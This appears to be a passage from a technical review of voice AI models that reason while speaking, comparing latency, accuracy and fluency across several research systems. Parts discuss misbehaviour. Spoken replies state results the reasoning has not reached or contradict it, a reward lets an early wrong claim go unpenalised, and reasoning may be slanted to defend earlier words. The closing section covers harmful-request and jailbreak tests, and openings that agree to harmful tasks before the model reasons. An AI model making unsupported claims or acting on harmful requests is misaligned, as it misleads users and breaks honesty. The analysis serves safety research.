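The reasoning also has to end before the reply does. Chiang and colleagues removed every training example with more chunks of reasoning than of text, and the trained model kept to this pattern, with STITCH-R averaging 3.2 chunks of reasoning and 5.7 of text on GSM8K. A problem that needed 1,000 reasoning tokens would need at least ten chunks of speech, or about 20 seconds, to cover them, so the method is poorly suited to hard questions with short answers.

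### Two spoken tokens, then eight silent ones

*Mini-Omni-Reasoner* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) alternates between reasoning and replying much faster. In each cycle, its thinker, which started as Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, writes two tokens of the reply and eight of reasoning, and the talker voices only the reply. At 100 tokens a second, this gives 20 reply tokens a second, more than the 12.5 that Xie and colleagues consider necessary for smooth playback. The reasoning delays the start of the reply by less than a tenth of a second.

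When the model alternates this quickly, its reply can easily give a result before the reasoning has reached it, a problem Xie and colleagues call anticipation drift. After 40 reasoning tokens, the model has written ten reply tokens, enough for a complete answer about ounces. Xie and colleagues tried to keep this problem out of their three million training examples by starting the reasoning with the calculation and the reply with a softer opening. They then used a GPT model to check the two in their interleaved order and reject examples in which the reply gave a result too soon.

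The trained model scored 68.6% on Spoken-MQA, a test of spoken math, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 63.7%. The trained model's replies averaged 43 words, compared with 116 for Qwen2.5-Omni, which speaks its working aloud. Interleaving may not explain the higher accuracy, since the model also trained on three million extra math problems. Testing a version that trained on the same problems but finished reasoning before speaking would have shown whether interleaving helped, but Xie and colleagues don't report one.

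The fixed ratio also wastes spare time. A 43-word reply takes roughly 15 seconds to say, but the thinker can write it in about three. The model therefore fixes its last words long before it speaks them, and could have spent most of the remaining time reasoning.

### Two copies of one model

Interleaving keeps interrupting the reasoning. In *Mind-Paced Speaking*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes both the reasoning and the reply less coherent. They instead run two copies of the voice model Step-Audio 2. One copy, the "Formulation Brain", reasons without a break. After every 80 reasoning tokens, the other copy, the "Articulation Brain", receives all the reasoning so far along with its own earlier words. It then continues the reply with 20 text tokens and 80 speech tokens.

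In one of the paper's examples, a man called Robin has hair 16 inches long, cuts off 11 inches, and then grows 12 more. The speaking copy begins before any reasoning exists, with "Robin's hair started at 16 inches. He cut off 11". The first piece of reasoning gives 5 inches remaining, which the speaking copy then says. The second gives 17 inches before the speaking copy has reached the final sum.

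The next table shows results on Spoken-MQA.

| Method | Reasoning tokens before the reply | Arithmetic | Word problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 47.6% | 73.8% | 70.6% |
| Speak first | 0 | 77.3% | 94.9% | 92.8% |
| Reason briefly, then speak | 80 | 86.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% |
| All reasoning first | 762 | 89.0% | 93.6% | 93.0% |

Speaking first does not lower scores on word problems, where the model can begin by repeating parts of the story. On bare arithmetic, it lowers the score by almost 12 points compared with reasoning first, because the reply soon has to state the answer. Letting the model reason for 80 tokens before it speaks recovers most of the loss. This head start also seems to help in conversation. On the harder English part of URO-Bench, a test of spoken dialogue, the version with the head start averaged 85.0, compared with 74.8 for the version that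 speaks first.

The 22-point gain over direct answers overstates the method's benefit, because Step-Audio 2 scored 88.8% before this training and the method improves on that by four or five points. Running two copies also takes more computation, and Wu, Zhang and colleagues report the delay in tokens rather than seconds. StepFun nevertheless uses the method in a released model, Step-Audio R1.1.

### A small module that reports progress

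Ao and colleagues' thinker-talker model gives progress reports while it reasons and answers only once the reasoning is complete. It has an extra language model with 0.5 billion parameters that writes short sentences for the voice while the much larger thinker reasons.

As soon as the question ends, the small model writes a sentence based on the question alone. For a problem about a fish pond, it writes that it needs to work out how many fish disappeared. The thinker keeps reasoning and emits a trigger token whenever it reaches an interim conclusion. The small model can then write another sentence, using the question, its own earlier sentences and the thinker's hidden states for the reasoning so far. The talker speaks these sentences and then the thinker's answer.

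Talking and reasoning rarely take the same time, so Ao and colleagues added a scheduling rule. If the speech runs out before the reasoning finishes, the system speaks a sentence about the latest finished paragraph of reasoning. If the reasoning finishes first, the system cancels every sentence it hasn't yet turned into audio, finishes the one it is speaking and moves on to the answer.

The table gives results on the word problems in Spoken-MQA when the thinker generates 40 tokens a second. The last column shows how long the progress reports keep playing after the answer is ready.

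| Method | Accuracy | Silence | Added speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 74.5% | not reported | none |
| Reason in silence first | 88.5% | 12.82 s | none |
| Think aloud, without the scheduling rule | 87.6% | 1.03 s | 19.92 s |
| Think aloud, with the scheduling rule | 87.6% | 0.36 s | 4.34 s |

Thinking aloud removes nearly all of the silence but lowers accuracy by about one point. If the reasoning takes as long as it would in silence, the answer also starts later, after about 17 seconds instead of 13.

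Thinking aloud is worthwhile on slow hardware but not on fast hardware. At 160 tokens a second, the same reasoning would take about 3.2 seconds, within the four seconds that users tolerated in the study by Maslych and colleagues. Thinking aloud at that speed would add 5.66 seconds of speech, nearly tripling the wait for the answer.

Ao and colleagues compared progress reports with silence at the slower speed, using 50 multi-step problems. Three annotators per problem heard both versions of the reply. They preferred the version with progress reports in 85.3% of comparisons and found it more responsive in 99.3%. They also rated the speech 4.01 out of 5 for naturalness.

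This shows only that progress reports are better than a long silence. Annotators might also have preferred a plain "Let me think" to silence in many of the same comparisons. Ao and colleagues leave that test to future work, and they don't compare thinking aloud with interleaving. The annotators were judging replies to someone else's question, so they may have been more patient with the extra talk than a person who needed the answer.

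### Rewards for short reasoning and fluent speech

A model that starts speaking quickly can still leave long silences in its reply. In *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025), the text model Qwen3-32B reasoned and wrote its reply at the same time, while a text-to-speech system voiced the reply. On competition math problems, the first word came after 5.4 seconds, but the silences added up to 486 seconds. The model solved 49% of the problems this way, compared with 53% when it reasoned first and 20% with no reasoning.

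Training can keep each block of reasoning short enough to finish while the speech plays. *Thinking-while-speaking* does this for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with a method called InterRS. SFT on about 12,000 examples first teaches the thinker to alternate between silent and spoken segments, with about four times as much reasoning as speech. GRPO then trains it further with a combination of three rewards.

The first reward concerns length. If reasoning segment $i$ has $L_i$ words and the target is $L^*$, its score is

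$$r_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{L_i - L^*}{L^*/2}\right)^2\right)$$

If the target is 40 words, a 40-word segment scores 1, a 50-word segment scores 0.75, and a segment of 60 or more words scores 0. The reward is the average over all segments, or zero if the reply breaks the alternating format. Very short segments also lose points, so the model can't earn the reward by skipping the reasoning.

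The second reward is for accuracy and depends only on the final answer. The third is for fluency, measured by the probability that a fixed language model assigns to the spoken segments joined together. Only correct replies that are more fluent than the group's average can earn this reward. Without the correctness requirement, a fluent wrong answer could score well.

InterRS averaged 49.3% over two logic tests and two math tests. A version trained to reason before speaking averaged 51.1%, and one trained to give a brief spoken explanation without silent reasoning averaged 36.9%. Most of InterRS's performance came from SFT, since it already averaged 47.2% before GRPO.

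In a separate math-only test, the length reward cut total reasoning from about 129 tokens to 105 with no change in accuracy. Smoother training data and the fluency reward then raised a judge's fluency rating from 1.65 to 1.83 out of 2. The paper describes the responses as instant but doesn't report the delay in seconds.

All three rewards score only the thinker's text, but they help determine what the user hears before the reasoning is complete.

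### Words the reasoning hasn't justified

When a model reasons first, every spoken segment can depend on the whole reasoning trace. When it speaks early, segment $s_k$ depends only on the part of the trace that exists so far:

$$P(s_k \mid x,\, z_{1:m_k},\, s_{1:k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the reasoning trace and $m_k$ is the number of reasoning tokens available when the model writes segment $k$. For a model that speaks before it reasons, $m_1$ is zero. Alignment that relies on the model thinking a request through can't affect words the model chose before thinking it through.

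Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and correct it. This only takes extra time when the model reasons silently, but a user who hears the mistake aloud may act on it or stop listening before the correction. *Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that repeated revisions in spoken dialogue damage users' trust.

Training can encourage premature claims. Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Step-Audio 2 on reasoning traces cut off after the first few steps, each paired with the complete correct answer. This teaches the speaking copy to continue smoothly from unfinished reasoning, but it may also teach it to state results that the reasoning hasn't reached. In InterRS, the accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so a reply that says "48" early on and ends with the correct "32" still gets the full accuracy reward.

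The model might also slant its later reasoning to defend what it has already said. This is possible in STITCH because each chunk of reasoning follows the spoken words in the same sequence. Chiang and colleagues also tried a version that hid the spoken words from the reasoning, and accuracy on math was similar. That is mildly reassuring for math, where a wrong step tends to be easy to spot, but it is weaker evidence about judgments such as whether to refuse, where a model can find reasons for either side.

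In Mind-Paced Speaking, the reasoning copy doesn't receive the spoken words. This prevents it from adjusting its reasoning to fit them, but also from detecting errors that appear only in the speech.

### How spoken words return to the thinker

Ao and colleagues' thinker also reasons without its progress reports in its context, but it has them when it writes its answer. The system appends to the reasoning trace each sentence the voice has finished. It leaves out cancelled sentences because the user never heard them.

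This helps the answer follow naturally from what the user has heard, but it also makes the thinker more likely to agree with a progress report that was wrong. The training data does little to counter this. DeepSeek-R1 was shown the correct final answer and told not to contradict it when writing the progress reports, and it then adjusted the answer to follow on from them. The thinker therefore saw few, if any, examples of taking back something the voice had said. In use, the small model has to report progress without a final answer to consult.

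One of Ao and colleagues' examples shows a false progress report. Julia's boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet she rows, she rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The thinker treats "64 seconds" as a typo, and the spoken output gives the distance as 64 feet. Uncorrected, this error would lead to an answer of 12.8 liters, but the user interrupts to correct it and the model reaches the right answer, 16 liters.

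The example is also the best argument for thinking aloud, because a model reasoning in silence would have given the user no chance to interrupt. But Ao and colleagues wrote it to illustrate a possible future use. Their system doesn't yet handle interruptions, and a user who hadn't noticed the error would have heard the model confidently state something false.

### Counting contradictions

Ao and colleagues describe the progress reports as generally consistent with the final answers, but they don't count contradictions. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4o check 1,310 replies to GSM8K problems and found that in about 5%, the speech included a result that the reasoning hadn't yet worked out. In one, the speech gives 40% of a city's fireworks as 120 before the reasoning does the multiplication. That number is right, so the 5% is a rate of unsupported statements rather than false ones.

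The language model DeepSeek-V3 rated the fluency of InterRS's replies, giving 0 if the spoken segments contradict each other, 1 if they are correct but disjointed and 2 if they flow well. The share of contradictory replies is not reported separately, but an average of 1.83 means that at most 8.5% scored 0. For the version with an average of 1.65, the limit is 17.5%. The true shares could be much lower.

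In ConvFill, a cascade by Srinivas and colleagues, a small text model with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters starts talking at once while a much larger model, such as GPT-5.5, works on the answer. The small model fills the time with phrases that suit the conversation, then puts the larger model's findings into its own words. The researchers measure contradictions directly, using a classifier to check whether any of the filler conflicts with those findings.

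On two sets of factual questions, between 2% and 13% of the filler did, depending on the small model. On MultiWOZ, a set of longer conversations in which people try to complete tasks, the rate was 14% to 19% for several of the small models. For example, the assistant might say "Sure, I can book that for you" and then find that the hotel is full.

Larger filler models weren't reliably better, and on MultiWOZ they contradicted the findings more often. Perhaps more capable models make more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. The rates are rough because the classifier makes mistakes and the tests used text rather than speech. They are still high, given that the developers had screened the training data for filler that claimed results before the findings arrived. Filler that made fewer specific claims would be safer, though it might sound duller.

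### Harmful replies that start early

The closest evidence on safety comes from a text model. Yakushev and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on 200 harmful requests and attempts to get around its safety training. Their method has the model write its reasoning and its reply in parallel. After every 20 reasoning tokens, or sooner if a paragraph ends, the method uses a hidden yes-or-no question to check whether the model has thought enough to write the next part of the reply. If "no" is more likely than "yes", the reply pauses.

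GPT-4o counted a reply as harmful only if it gave instructions that someone could act on.

| Method | Harmful replies | Median time to first word |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 6.5% | 0.1 s |
| All reasoning first | 12.5% | 41.3 s |
| Reasoning while replying | 10.0% | not reported |
| All reasoning first, with instructions to check safety | 0.0% | 32.3 s |
| Reasoning while replying, with instructions to check safety | 0.5% | 22.2 s |

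Replying before it finished reasoning didn't make the model less safe here. The instructions affected safety far more than whether the reply came before or after the reasoning. With the instructions, only one reply in 200 was harmful. Without them, the model was less safe when it reasoned than when it answered at once, so waiting for the reasoning to finish doesn't by itself prevent harmful replies.

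But the safe version still took 22 seconds to begin, which is far too long for a phone call. The test also scored whole replies, so it would miss a reply that opened by agreeing to help and then refused. Such an opening is a minor flaw in text but more serious in speech, because a user may interrupt after hearing only the agreement.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) suggests that most of the wait may be unnecessary. In several families of open text models, a simple classifier could predict with about 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse, before the model had written any reasoning. The decision rarely changed after about the first 20% of the reasoning. If this holds for voice models, letting the model reason briefly before it speaks, as with the 80 tokens in Mind-Paced Speaking, might catch many of the cases in which reasoning changes the decision. It would catch fewer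 when the reasoning is long, because 20% can then be several hundred tokens.

A small model that speaks first creates a different problem, because the thinker's refusals don't cover what it says. In Ao and colleagues' system, every reply begins with a sentence that acknowledges the task, before the thinker has reasoned about whether to help. An opening such as "Okay, I need to figure out how to do this" is inappropriate if the request is harmful. Preference training on the thinker's answers wouldn't score that opening or change the small model's weights. It could even disrupt the small model's later sentences, which depend on the thinker's hidden states, much as retraining the thinker garbled the talker's output in *Duopra*.

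Developers would need to give the small model its own safety training, or limit its first sentence to something neutral. Neither Ao and colleagues nor the papers on STITCH, Mini-Omni-Reasoner, Mind-Paced Speaking and InterRS report safety tests. It is unknown how often these systems say something unsafe before their reasoning catches up.

A filter on the text plan may not be able to judge a reply from a single phrase. "You can take both of these together" might be a safe answer or the first half of a warning about the dose, and waiting for the full sentence could add a second or two of delay.

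A voice model can correct something it said, but it may be unable to reverse a payment or unsend a message. The risk grows when a model reasons while the user is still talking, as in *SHANKS*, because the user may change the request after the model has acted on it. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests using early guesses for searches and draft plans, but not for irreversible actions. It also proposes that tests track what a system revised or cancelled, and whether any action took effect before the correction. The same kind of log would work for speech, with each spoken claim stored alongside the reasoning the model had done by that point.
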